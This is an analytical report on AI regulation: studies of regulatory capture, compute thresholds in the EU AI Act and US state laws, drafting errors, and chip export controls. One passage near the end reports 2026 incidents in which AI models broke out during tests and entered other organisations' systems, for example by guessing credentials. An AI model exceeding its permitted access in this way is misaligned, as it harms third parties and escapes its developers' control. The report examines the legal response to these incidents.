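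The researchers kept only articles whose titles contained at least one word from a list that included "Musk", "OpenAI", "antitrust", "policy" and "rule". This filter favours stories about famous companies and their legal troubles, which may help explain why alleged breaches and strained readings of existing law were so frequent. Breaking copyright law may do serious harm, but it doesn't by itself redirect a rule or a regulator.

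The labels also depended heavily on judgement. Before discussion, the two readers had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and no mechanisms in common in 35. One reader classed a partnership between Mistral and a German defence company as economic coercion of the government, a label the team later dropped. Discussion presumably removed many mistakes, but another team might have settled on different labels.

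The study counts arguments as signs of capture whether or not they are true, which makes it hard to tell capture apart from persuasion. The most common justification the researchers found, in 16% of articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. Another was that lawmakers misunderstand the technology. Some rules do stifle innovation and some lawmakers do misunderstand AI, even though companies also use these claims to escape rules they dislike.

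Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and that their results are not evidence of cause. Their study is more useful as a list of places to look for capture. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) applied a related method to six US Senate hearings on AI, recording who testified and which shared ideas about AI came up. Hearings have complete transcripts and witness lists, so this approach does not depend on what a newspaper chose to report. However, a witness who repeats an industry idea may have reached it independently.

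### What companies put in writing

Public comments on proposed American rules leave a fuller record. Tran and colleagues used them to look for the information capture that Wagner described. They found 40 federal dockets, or case files, that were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response. These had received 13,698 comments, of which 2,664 remained after the researchers removed those under two pages, copies from mass campaigns and files without usable text. They used a language model to extract the citations and checked its output against 101 comments they had marked up by hand.

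A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a university comment of the same length cited nearly ten. The table gives each group's rate as a multiple of the businesses' rate. "Unclear" marks a difference that could be due to chance.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Government sources | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Universities | 2.4 | about 8 | 1.6 (unclear) | 1.2 (unclear) |
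| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 | 2.8 (unclear) |
| Trade associations | 1.7 | 1.1 (unclear) | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Types of commenter did not differ reliably in how much they cited their own material, though about half of business comments did so. The researchers had expected companies to cite themselves more than others did, because an earlier study of the food industry had found this. Just 38 commenters made 55% of all self-citations: 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations.

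Preprints, which are papers released before peer review, made up 42% of citations to research. This share did not differ reliably between types of commenter after the researchers adjusted for comment length and for repeated comments by the same organisation. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 401 later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. But when businesses cited their own research, 64% of those citations were to preprints, compared with 38.5% for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations, and the researchers offer the difference as a lead for further study. Universities cited their own research more often than businesses did, in 40% of cases compared with 16%.

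Tran and colleagues found little sign that comments alone are a route to information capture, because businesses did not supply most of the formal evidence. If anything, officials who read only the citations would have learned more from universities and civil society. This counts against a simple version of the theory, but the method could easily have missed a subtler one. Wagner worried about volume, and the comparison holds comment length constant, so a company that wrote five times as much as a charity would not look unusual for that reason. The researchers also excluded any attachments after the first, which sometimes included research papers. Overlong appendices are one obvious way to overwhelm an official, though only 165 submissions had more than one attachment.

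Citations are also an imperfect measure of technical information. A company can describe its own model in detail without citing anything, and no university could check the description. Websites were the most cited type of source, and the category mixes news stories with company blogs and technical reports. Many of the dockets have not yet produced a regulation, so the researchers could not test whether this evidence changed any regulations. They believe industry has an enormous advantage elsewhere, through the media, lobbying and testimony to Congress.

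### When an agency replies

Comparing what people asked for with the final text comes closer to measuring influence. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, groups commenters into coalitions and judges, for a random sample of rules, whether each coalition got the outcome it wanted. An unusual phrase that appears in a company's letter and then in a rule is even stronger evidence, unless the company and the regulator both copied it from somewhere else, as New York's legislators copied California's definitions.

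Only a third of proposed obligations survive to the final rule, according to Andrew Leahey in the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Notice & Comment*. At that rate, if a trade association asked an agency to drop twelve obligations and the agency ignored the request, it would still drop eight of them on average. Eight deletions could therefore look like successful lobbying even if the request had no effect.

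Counting how often an agency mentions industry when it explains a rule would also exaggerate industry's influence. Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), which Tran and colleagues summarise, analysed 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. When an agency cited a public comment, the binding text stayed the same roughly two-thirds of the time. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love's explanation is that a court may later ask whether the agency considered important objections, so it answers the groups most likely to sue but keeps its own policy.

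Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?* similarly found that agencies gave much more detailed replies to comments about a rule's legal basis than to others, but rarely changed policy because of them. Requests to clarify wording led to changes more than half the time, much more often than requests to change the substance. But a clarification can matter a lot if it narrows a definition, as the disputes over reportable incidents in California show.

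Love's result doesn't rule out capture by the industry. The remaining third may include the changes worth the most money. A company that likes a weak proposal gets what it wants if the text stays the same, and a company that shaped the proposal before publication may have nothing left to ask for. Earlier work by Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules, while more recent computer analyses of large numbers of comments have found weak links at best between what commenters requested and what the final rules said. The findings may differ partly because the studies examined different agencies and kinds of change.

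Yackee also distinguishes influence from control in *Reconsidering Agency Capture During Regulatory Policymaking* (2013). If an agency accepts one suggestion each from a developer, a union and a university, all three have influenced it but none controls it. She counts only control by outsiders as capture. This definition has the advantage of not requiring her to define the public interest, but it would overlook a company that obtains one very harmful exemption without generally controlling the agency.

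### Where the industry stayed away

The most direct test of causation would compare rules made with and without the industry's involvement. AI companies lobby in most places likely to pass a serious AI law, so the best available comparison is usually between more lobbying and less. Illinois kept its audit duty when Anthropic and OpenAI were not among the opponents, which suggests that opposition had mattered in other states. But the Illinois vote also came later, after the alarm over Mythos.

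Such comparisons can also mislead because companies choose where to lobby. They have most reason to lobby where a strict law is likely, so the places with the most lobbyists might end up with the strictest laws even if the lobbyists weakened every one of them. Comparing clauses within one law has a similar flaw. If legislators dropped only the clauses that companies fought, that is some evidence of influence. But companies fight the expensive clauses, and legislators might have dropped those for their cost alone.

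Carpenter and Moss criticise a 1987 study by the economists Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas for drawing too much from a comparison of this kind. Bartel and Thomas found that American workplace safety and environmental rules weighed more heavily on small firms and on industries in Southern states. They concluded that the rules had become a way to enrich some firms at their rivals' expense. But a fixed cost weighs more on a small firm regardless of who wrote the rule or why.

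A standards body could test the influence of company experts by admitting them to half of its working groups, chosen by lot. If those groups consistently wrote looser standards than the others, the experts' presence would almost certainly be the cause. Someone would still have to judge whether the looser standards were worse, because the experts might have removed tests that didn't work.

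## Do computing-power thresholds cover the right models?

A rule that no company has influenced can still rest on a false assumption about AI. Frontier laws assume that training compute, the total computation that goes into training a model, indicates how capable the model is and therefore how much harm it could do. This assumption matters more than most because it determines which models the laws cover. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

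### Why lawmakers count operations

Training compute is a rough guide to a model's capability. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of 231 language models in which those trained with more compute were generally better at predicting text. But compute correlates only weakly with a model's average score across many tasks, and it doesn't reliably predict the score on any single task.

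Compute also has practical advantages for a legislator. A developer has to reserve thousands of chips for months, so it knows roughly how much compute a model will need before training starts. This lets California regulate a company that has only begun to train a frontier model. A cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model's design. Since the largest training runs cost many millions of dollars, a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, recommend using the threshold only as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first legal instrument to use a compute threshold, which it set at 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

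The laws count the total number of operations, not how many a computer performs each second. Pistillo and colleagues compare the total to the distance a car has travelled, so a chip's performance would be the car's speed. The two are easy to confuse because their abbreviations, FLOP and FLOP/s, are nearly identical. Policy documents can add to the confusion by describing the total with the word "power", which normally means a rate. SB 1047 referred to "a quantity of computing power", and Pinsent Masons' *EU moves to clarify AI Act scope for gen-AI* calls FLOP "a measure of computing power".

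The states' threshold is a total number of operations. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 100,000 of them running at 40% of their top speed would reach the threshold in 29 days. If the threshold were a number of operations per second, a developer would need 100 billion of these chips to reach it, and the laws would cover nobody.

### Working out the total

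For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter to process it, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more, for a total of about six.

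| Hypothetical model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Above the EU's line? | Above the states' line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Medium | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Large | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

The medium model has the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Erben and colleagues report that a much more detailed calculation for that model gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, so the shortcut loses little accuracy.

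N includes only the parameters that the model uses for each token. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, its training compute is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. Mistakenly counting every parameter would give about 6 × 10²⁵, well above the threshold.

A regulator can check the result by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the share of top speed they achieved. The two methods differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average. This difference seldom matters when the thresholds are ten times apart, but a model at 9 × 10²⁴ by one method could be at 1.3 × 10²⁵ by the other. Erben and colleagues propose requiring developers to report both figures and use their geometric mean.

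Deciding which computation to count is harder. The AI Act's recitals include the generation of synthetic data, which is training material written by another model. Erben and colleagues would leave out any data that developers could reuse for other models, partly because nobody can reliably tell how much of a dataset is synthetic. They would also leave out failed experiments. These choices are reasonable, but they give developers some freedom to move computation into categories that don't count.

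### How the measure drifts

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Suppose that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶ ÷ 3², or about 1.1 × 10²⁵, in two years. About five weeks after that, a developer could produce it without crossing even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. A model that barely crosses the states' higher threshold today could have an equally capable successor below it within months.

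Meanwhile, the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, they would become about 20 times larger in two years, and a threshold that once covered only a few leading models would cover many ordinary ones. A fixed threshold therefore becomes too high to catch a particular ability, and also too low to single out the most advanced models.

Whether a legislature should raise or lower its computing-power threshold depends on the threshold's purpose. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so a threshold that rises with the frontier suits it. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the number of people killed or injured and the amount of damage. Those amounts don't change as models improve, which is an argument for lowering California's threshold over time. But if California lowered it threefold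 each year, the law would soon cover large numbers of old models, many of which society may have learned to live with.

Three techniques make the drift worse.

The first is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. The small model acquires some of the large one's ability, but its compute total doesn't include the compute used to train the large one. Specialised training on synthetic data can have a similar effect. In one experiment that Erben and colleagues describe, it raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68% on a test of school mathematics, using about 2% of the original compute. Small models still seem to be worse at reasoning across different subjects, so these methods probably improve narrow skills more than general ability. But a narrow skill such as hacking can be dangerous by itself. New York's legislators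 wrote a separate clause for distilled models, which has its own difficulties.

Reinforcement learning is another source of drift. After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, a developer can have the model attempt problems and reward it for good answers. DeepSeek used about 20% of its compute on this later training for R1, a model built on V3, and the model's reasoning improved by more than that share would suggest. California's statute counts reinforcement learning towards the total, but that hardly helps if a small addition brings a large improvement. A developer that used 7 × 10²⁴ operations on pretraining and followed DeepSeek's proportions would finish at 8.75 × 10²⁴, still below the EU's threshold.

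The total also depends on whether it includes the model's practice attempts. For AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go, choosing each practice move took about 500 times as much computation as learning from it. Erben and colleagues would count both, because the practice depended on the model's state at the time. But they would not require developers to track minor techniques in detail if together these used less than 20% of the total. R1's later training was about that size, so the exemption could cover the technique that changed the model most. They would still let the regulator ask for those figures, but it would first need to know that it had reason to ask.

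The third technique adds computation when someone uses the model, by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers at once might take only 10²⁴ in one that samples and reasons repeatedly. None of the laws it reviews bases a duty on computation during use. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that any measure of performance should include it.

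Adding the computation used to run a model to its training total would not work, however. The medium model in the table needs about 8 × 10¹¹ operations to write a token. If it made a thousand attempts at a hard problem, each 10,000 tokens long, it would use about 8 × 10¹⁸, less than a four-millionth of its training compute. Those attempts might allow it to solve a problem it would otherwise fail, but they would bring it almost no closer to a legal threshold. Adding up the computation of all users would mostly measure how popular a model is. Testing models with a generous allowance of computation would be more useful, but that requirement belongs in a law's duties rather than its threshold.

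### When someone else changes the model

The EU also needs to decide when a company that modifies another's model takes on the legal duties of a provider. According to Pinsent Masons, the AI Office proposed in spring 2025 that a company would count as the provider of a systemic-risk model if its modification used more than a third of 10²⁵ operations. Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) reports that the Commission issued its guidelines on 18 July that year. The final version sets the cutoff at a third of the original model's training compute, or a third of the legal threshold if the modifier can't find out that figure. For the medium model, a third of the original compute is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations.

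The rule sensibly protects the many businesses that make small adjustments. The AI Office said in the spring that it knew of no modification large enough to make the modifier a new provider of a systemic-risk model. But if later training takes 20% of a model's total compute, it uses only a quarter as much as the original training, so a company could do to someone else's model what DeepSeek did to its own and stay outside the rule. The original provider would still have duties for the model it released, but it might never learn of the change.

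### How many models are over each line?

In mid-2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, listed 33 models that had probably been trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. It had numerical estimates for 25 of them, and only two were above 10²⁶. Epoch put xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶, though it called the Claude figure speculative. It couldn't tell whether another 22 models were over the EU's 10²⁵ threshold.

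That list is now well out of date. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about ten notable models above 10²⁶ by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its projections for the start of 2027 ranged from roughly 10 in the cautious scenario to roughly 80 in the aggressive one. They count a model and its later-trained versions as one, so a law that treated each version separately would cover more models. Forecasts for the EU's threshold are even less certain. Those in Erben and colleagues' study, for dates between August 2025 and August 2026, range from 25 to 2,007 models.

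Outsiders often have to estimate a model's training compute from its test scores, a method that Epoch found to be wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Even a small error can change whether a model is covered. Epoch estimated from training cost and chip rental prices that the French company Mistral used 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train Mistral Large. If the true figure were 10% lower, the model would be below the 10²⁵ threshold.

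The EU's threshold appears to cover some models it shouldn't and miss some it should cover. Epoch's list of models above it includes GPT-4 and Inflection-2, both from 2023, which newer models far outperform. Making their providers assess systemic risk would probably achieve little. Epoch thought OpenAI's small reasoning models, such as o3-mini and o4-mini, were probably below the threshold, and by the formula, DeepSeek's R1 was too.

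Over-inclusion can weaken enforcement as well as waste companies' money. The unit that evaluates models for the Commission has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), so even the 33 models of mid-2025 would have left it with barely one person per model. But over-inclusion is easier to correct than under-inclusion, since the AI Act allows a provider to argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. A developer below the threshold has no reason to draw attention to itself, so under-inclusion may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

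### The dispute over the EU's line

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it twice a year, so that it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The Commission's own research service, the Joint Research Centre, published their study, but they are outside experts and state that their advice is not the Commission's position.

The paper's argument depends heavily on how many models officials can examine properly. That is a practical concern, but it makes the choice of which models count as risky depend on the regulator's budget, and the EU could hire more evaluators instead. The paper acknowledges that better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but it prefers to deal with capable models below the threshold by other means, because lowering it would bring in many older models. It also accepts that compute thresholds would stop working if developers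 mostly reused existing models and improved them with little extra compute. It reports no sign of this in 2025, though it adds that a year earlier its authors would not have predicted how much compute DeepSeek put into later training.

One option is a floating threshold, set at a tenth of the computing power used in the largest known training run. In mid-2025 that run was Grok-3's, so the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10²⁵ operations, and six of the models with estimates on Epoch's list would have exceeded it. A floating threshold rises with the largest run, so officials don't have to update it. However, one company's enormous run could lift the threshold above its rivals' models and free them from their duties overnight, and a developer might time its announcements to move the threshold.

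Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany were also pushing for a higher threshold, to ease the burden on local companies. Both Mistral models on Epoch's list would fall below 10²⁶, but so would almost all the American models with estimates, so the change would not favour European companies in particular. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent researcher who has long warned about AI's dangers, also supported revising the threshold, along with a mechanism for rebutting the presumption of risk. Since national interest and some expert advice both favour a higher threshold, raising it would not by itself be evidence of capture.

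Others doubt that any compute threshold can work for long. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, argue that the law should not favour one way of building AI over another, and that distillation and small specialised models could soon make compute a poor guide to risk. They want the AI Office to reconsider the role of compute. Their research had support from Amazon and Microsoft, among others, though they say their views are their own. The AI Office itself has called training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

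The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act but does not appear to have done so. It planned to brief member states in September 2025. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), relying on an internal note seen by the news service MLex, lists a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Two months later, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the following months.

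### What could replace it?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who considers fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". If she is right, legislators need a better way to sort models. The law firm Cravath (2026) lists several others, including test scores, revenue and numbers of users.

The most direct alternative is for a law to cover any model that passes a certain test of hacking or biological knowledge, however little compute it took to train. This would cover a dangerous distilled model and exempt a large but harmless one. But a developer can't test a model until it exists, and by then someone could already have stolen it. The result also depends on how hard the tester tries, and a company that wants to avoid regulation has a reason not to try hard. Models may have seen the questions during training,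 and a test that every new model passes can no longer distinguish between them. Some important abilities also lack a good test, as OpenAI conceded about long independent work when it defended its release of GPT-5.3-Codex. And a regulator that can't test every model still needs a way to choose which to test first, and compute may be good enough for that.

The size of the developer is easier to establish and indicates who can afford to comply, but it is a much weaker indicator of how dangerous a model is. A revenue test misses a well-funded start-up with few sales, and a test based on the number of users misses a model that a few criminals use in secret. Combining compute with revenue, as SB 53 does for its strictest duties, covers fewer models that pose little danger but also leaves out more of the dangerous ones.

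Legislators could also consider spending. SB 1047 covered a new model only if it exceeded 10²⁶ operations and its computing cost more than $100 million, which the California State Assembly's analysis cited as proof that the bill was not onerous. But the models a spending test covers also change over time, because chip prices change. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed would need about 69 million hours to perform 10²⁶ operations. At a rental price of $2 an hour, the computing would cost $139 million and the law would apply. If the price fell below $1.44, the computing for an equally capable model would cost less than $100 million and the law would not apply. Companies also pay different prices for the same chips, so unless the law fixed a standard price, it could cover one of two identical models and not the other.

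Finally, officials can designate models one by one. The AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of models with high-impact capabilities. That could bring in models the threshold misses without adding hundreds of old ones. But officials would first have to find out that a model was dangerous, and its developer could lobby or sue to stop them. The Commission also seems to be in no hurry to clarify when it would use this power. According to LexisNexis, the internal note listed the criteria for systemic risk among the items the Commission had deprioritised. California's officials have no such power under SB 53. If a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations turned out to be able to help plan a deadly attack, it would stay outside the law until the legislature changed the definition.

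## What other technical mistakes have got into AI rules?

A compute threshold can be slightly wrong and still cover most of the right models. Some other technical errors are worse, because they make a duty impossible to obey or let a company escape a rule by changing something unimportant. Legislators corrected several of these errors before the rules took effect. Experts still disagree about whether some others were mistakes.

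### Requirements nobody can meet

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act required the data behind high-risk AI systems to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Someone could check this for a short list of customers' birth dates, but not for millions of medical scans. Radiologists sometimes disagree about what a scan shows, so it isn't always clear which label is wrong. No collection of scans includes every rare disease, either.

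Fiazza, who was thinking of medical robots, soon objected that "it is not presently known how to fulfill the bill". Liza quotes and explains this objection in *Challenges of Enforcing Regulations in Artificial Intelligence Act*. To know that a dataset is complete, a developer would have to know how much data the system needs, and no theory of machine learning gives that number in advance. Many systems also learn from text or images that nobody has labelled, so it is unclear what would count as an error. A chatbot that has to understand misspelt messages may even need misspellings in its training data.

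The EU's legislators later corrected the wording. A later draft, quoted by the law firm Baker Botts, asked for data "appropriately vetted for errors". The current law, as published on the European Commission's page *Article 10*, requires data to be "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose. The Commission's plain-language summary on the same page still leaves out the qualification, so a small company that read only the summary would think its data had to be error-free.

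A recital, part of the explanatory text that precedes an EU law's articles, asked only for data "sufficiently" free of errors, so the 2021 wording was arguably never absolute. But a recital can't override an article, and few companies would want to rely on one when facing a large fine. The corrected wording also has a drawback, because officials now have to judge how much cleaning was possible.

California's SB 1047, as introduced in February 2024, let a developer avoid most of the bill's duties by certifying that a model would not have hazardous capabilities, but the developer had to decide this before training the model. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, objected in *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* that even experts on frontier models find new capabilities very difficult to predict.

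The bill's supporters reasonably replied that developers did not have to make the prediction, since one that was unsure could accept the safety duties instead. It could also argue that its model would perform worse than one already considered safe, which is an easier forecast. ITIF thought that accepting the duties was no real choice, because they involved nine steps, including following all the relevant guidance from several bodies as well as industry best practice. Because the certificate was made under penalty of perjury, ITIF also feared that a developer could be guilty of a felony if someone misused its model in a way it had not predicted. That fear was probably exaggerated, since perjury normally requires knowing that the statement is false. Later drafts dropped the advance certificate.

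The bill also required developers to be able to shut down a model promptly, along with all its copies and derivatives. A company can do this if it runs the model only on its own servers, but published weights can't be recalled, so no developer of an open model could have complied. Wiener later limited the duty to copies under the developer's control. Developers of open models could then comply, but the duty no longer covered copies outside their control, which would be the hardest to stop.

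The original shutdown duty was a technical error if legislators wanted open release to remain legal, because they had then misunderstood what a developer can control. If they thought the most dangerous models should stay closed, they understood the technology well enough, but an explicit ban on open release would have been more honest. CSIS calls the shutdown duty one of the bill's most controversial provisions and notes that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes it.

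### Definitions tied to one technique

Early drafts of the AI Act defined AI partly by a list of programming techniques. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a compromise text dated 29 November, kept the list and let the Commission update it. A year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the same text also made the worse mistake of stating that general-purpose AI should not trigger any of the Act's requirements. This mistake arose because the Act sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, such as screening job applicants, and a general-purpose system has no single purpose.

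Legislators fixed both mistakes before the Act became law by dropping the list of techniques and adding separate duties for general-purpose models. But the addition left the Act with what Meyers and colleagues call a "largely linear" chain, in which one company provides a model, another builds a system on it and a third uses the system.

Real products are often more complicated. Suppose a start-up publishes a small open model, a second company retrains it, and a cloud platform offers the retrained model alongside thousands of others. A travel agency then combines it with another developer's model and lets the two book and pay for flights. Meyers and colleagues point out that the Act barely addresses such platforms, although they could be well placed to spot risks and pass on information. AI agents don't fit easily into the Act's categories either, because much of the risk depends on what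 the user allows them to do. If the travel agency's assistant caused a serious incident, the Act might not require the agency and the start-up to share any information about it, because the start-up's model poses no systemic risk.

Some of this may not be a mistake. Meyers and colleagues accept that making one company mainly responsible for a product can be useful before it goes on sale. They also suggest that legislators may have left some of the gaps deliberately, to reduce the overall burden of regulation and give responsibility to the companies with better access to information. They propose a general duty on everyone involved to share the information that others need after release. This would suit complicated products better, but a regulator might find it harder to establish who had failed to do what.

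An early version of New York's RAISE Act counted a model as a frontier model if a developer had made it by distilling another frontier model. It defined distillation as a "supervised learning technique", which means learning from examples. But a developer can also use reinforcement learning, where a small model attempts problems and a frontier model grades its answers. The small model could acquire much of the same ability this way and arguably stay outside the definition.

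The clause also left out many developers one might expect it to cover. The version that passed in June 2025 applied only to companies above its $100 million spending threshold, so a start-up could distil a rival's model for $10 million and have no duties. It also exempted any distilled model that cost $5 million or less in computing. DeepSeek put the rental cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, which suggests that a developer could do a lot just below that limit.

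The distillation clause would at least have covered small, capable models made by the largest developers. The 2026 rewrite replaced the definition with California's, which has no such clause. New York therefore removed the faulty wording without solving the problem its legislators had correctly identified.

### Duties that begin too late

The AI Act is built like a product safety law. Its duties are tied to the moment when a company places a model on the market or puts a system into service, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before then. The Council's 2021 text had already added an exclusion for AI used only for research. Excluding research made sense when a failed experiment was unlikely to hurt anyone outside the laboratory.

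In 2026, models from three leading developers broke into other organisations' systems during tests. An OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google disclosed that a Gemini model had guessed credentials and entered three companies' systems.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. It did so after the AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). By early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that formal investigations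 could open that month or in January.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that it "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and that legislators never envisaged agents escaping from tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites both Scannell and an unnamed Commission official, who said that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could do so if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

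The comparison explains why the Commission wants to act, but it doesn't solve the problem in the Act's text. The Act never mentions escapes. Its exclusion for testing doesn't cover tests in "real world conditions", but that phrase refers to planned trials outside a laboratory. And if the Act applies only once a model escapes, it can't require the developer to contain the model beforehand, when containment would help.

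The Commission has also taken a broader view, telling Soares that providers of the most advanced models must manage systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. This is easier to defend for a model that the company later sells, because releasing it would bring it under the Act and the Commission could then ask how the company had handled the risks from the start. The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report required by the Act about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. The Commission therefore evidently believes that at least some duties apply to accidents in testing.

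Models that never go on sale are harder to bring under the Act. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, so on a plain reading it does not cover a model that never leaves the laboratory. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) cites OpenAI's technical report, which found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in.

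*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) argues that the duties could still apply to a model no customer has ever seen. A model usually needs tools, permissions and other software to do useful work inside a company, and together these make it an AI system. If the company starts using that system itself, it may have put the system into service. Recital 97 then treats the model inside it as placed on the market, so the duties apply.

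One objection is that the same recital excludes models used solely for research before release. Another is that recitals are not legally binding. The Act's definition of putting a system into service also refers to use "in the Union", whereas OpenAI and Anthropic do much of their work in California.

A separate exemption, Article 2(6), covers systems and models developed and used solely for "scientific research and development". Pistillo reads this narrowly, using a distinction from the EU's law on chemicals, which treats work as scientific research if it takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne of a substance a year. By that standard, a small experiment to understand how a model works would be exempt, but work to improve a commercial model would not. An experiment that broke into another company would hardly count as taking place under controlled conditions.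 Pistillo concedes that scale is an uncertain guide, because some pure science, such as the work at the Large Hadron Collider, is done on an enormous scale.

Both sides have reasonable arguments, and a court may have to decide between them. The text would be better if it said explicitly that the duties to contain and secure a model begin with training. The exemption could still protect university researchers and small experiments. Legislators have not yet made that change.

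### Counting deaths and dollars

The state laws define catastrophic risk by the size of the harm. California's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. CSIS found that all the current state bills it compared use similar figures, with thresholds of between 50 and 100 deaths. The EU's approach also covers disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm.

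Choosing a threshold of 50 deaths instead of 20 or 200 is a value judgement. The technical difficulty is that the size of a harm often depends on factors unrelated to the model. Suppose an AI agent disables a large hospital's software. Five patients might die if the staff restore it within an hour, and 60 if they take two days. The agent would have the same abilities and do the same thing in both cases, but only the second would count as a catastrophe.

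The words "single incident" create another gap. If criminals used a model to defraud 100,000 people of $20,000 each, the total loss would be $2 billion. The law might treat this as one incident or as 100,000 separate ones, each far below the threshold.

A high threshold has advantages. It keeps the strictest duties focused on disasters that ordinary lawsuits can't put right, and other laws already deal with fraud and smaller accidents. It is also easier to apply than a phrase such as "serious disruption". The duty to plan still begins before anyone has died, because large developers must assess the risk of a catastrophe in advance.

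These points justify the threshold in a law's planning duties much better than in its reporting duties. A developer can reasonably focus mostly on the worst outcomes when planning, but a high threshold for reports can mean the state gets no early warning, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

### Measures that companies can design around

The clearest example of a company designing around a technical measure comes from American export controls on AI chips, which are binding rules but aim mainly at national security. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that had a performance score of at least 4,800 and could also exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips. The score was a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

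The rule restricted only chips that exceeded both limits, so Nvidia could avoid it by lowering just one. About a month later it announced the A800, which did arithmetic as fast as its restricted A100 but exchanged data a third more slowly. It later modified its newer H100 in the same way to make the H800.

| Nvidia chip | Performance score | Data exchange, gigabytes per second | Restricted by the 2022 rule? | Restricted by the 2023 rule? |
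|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

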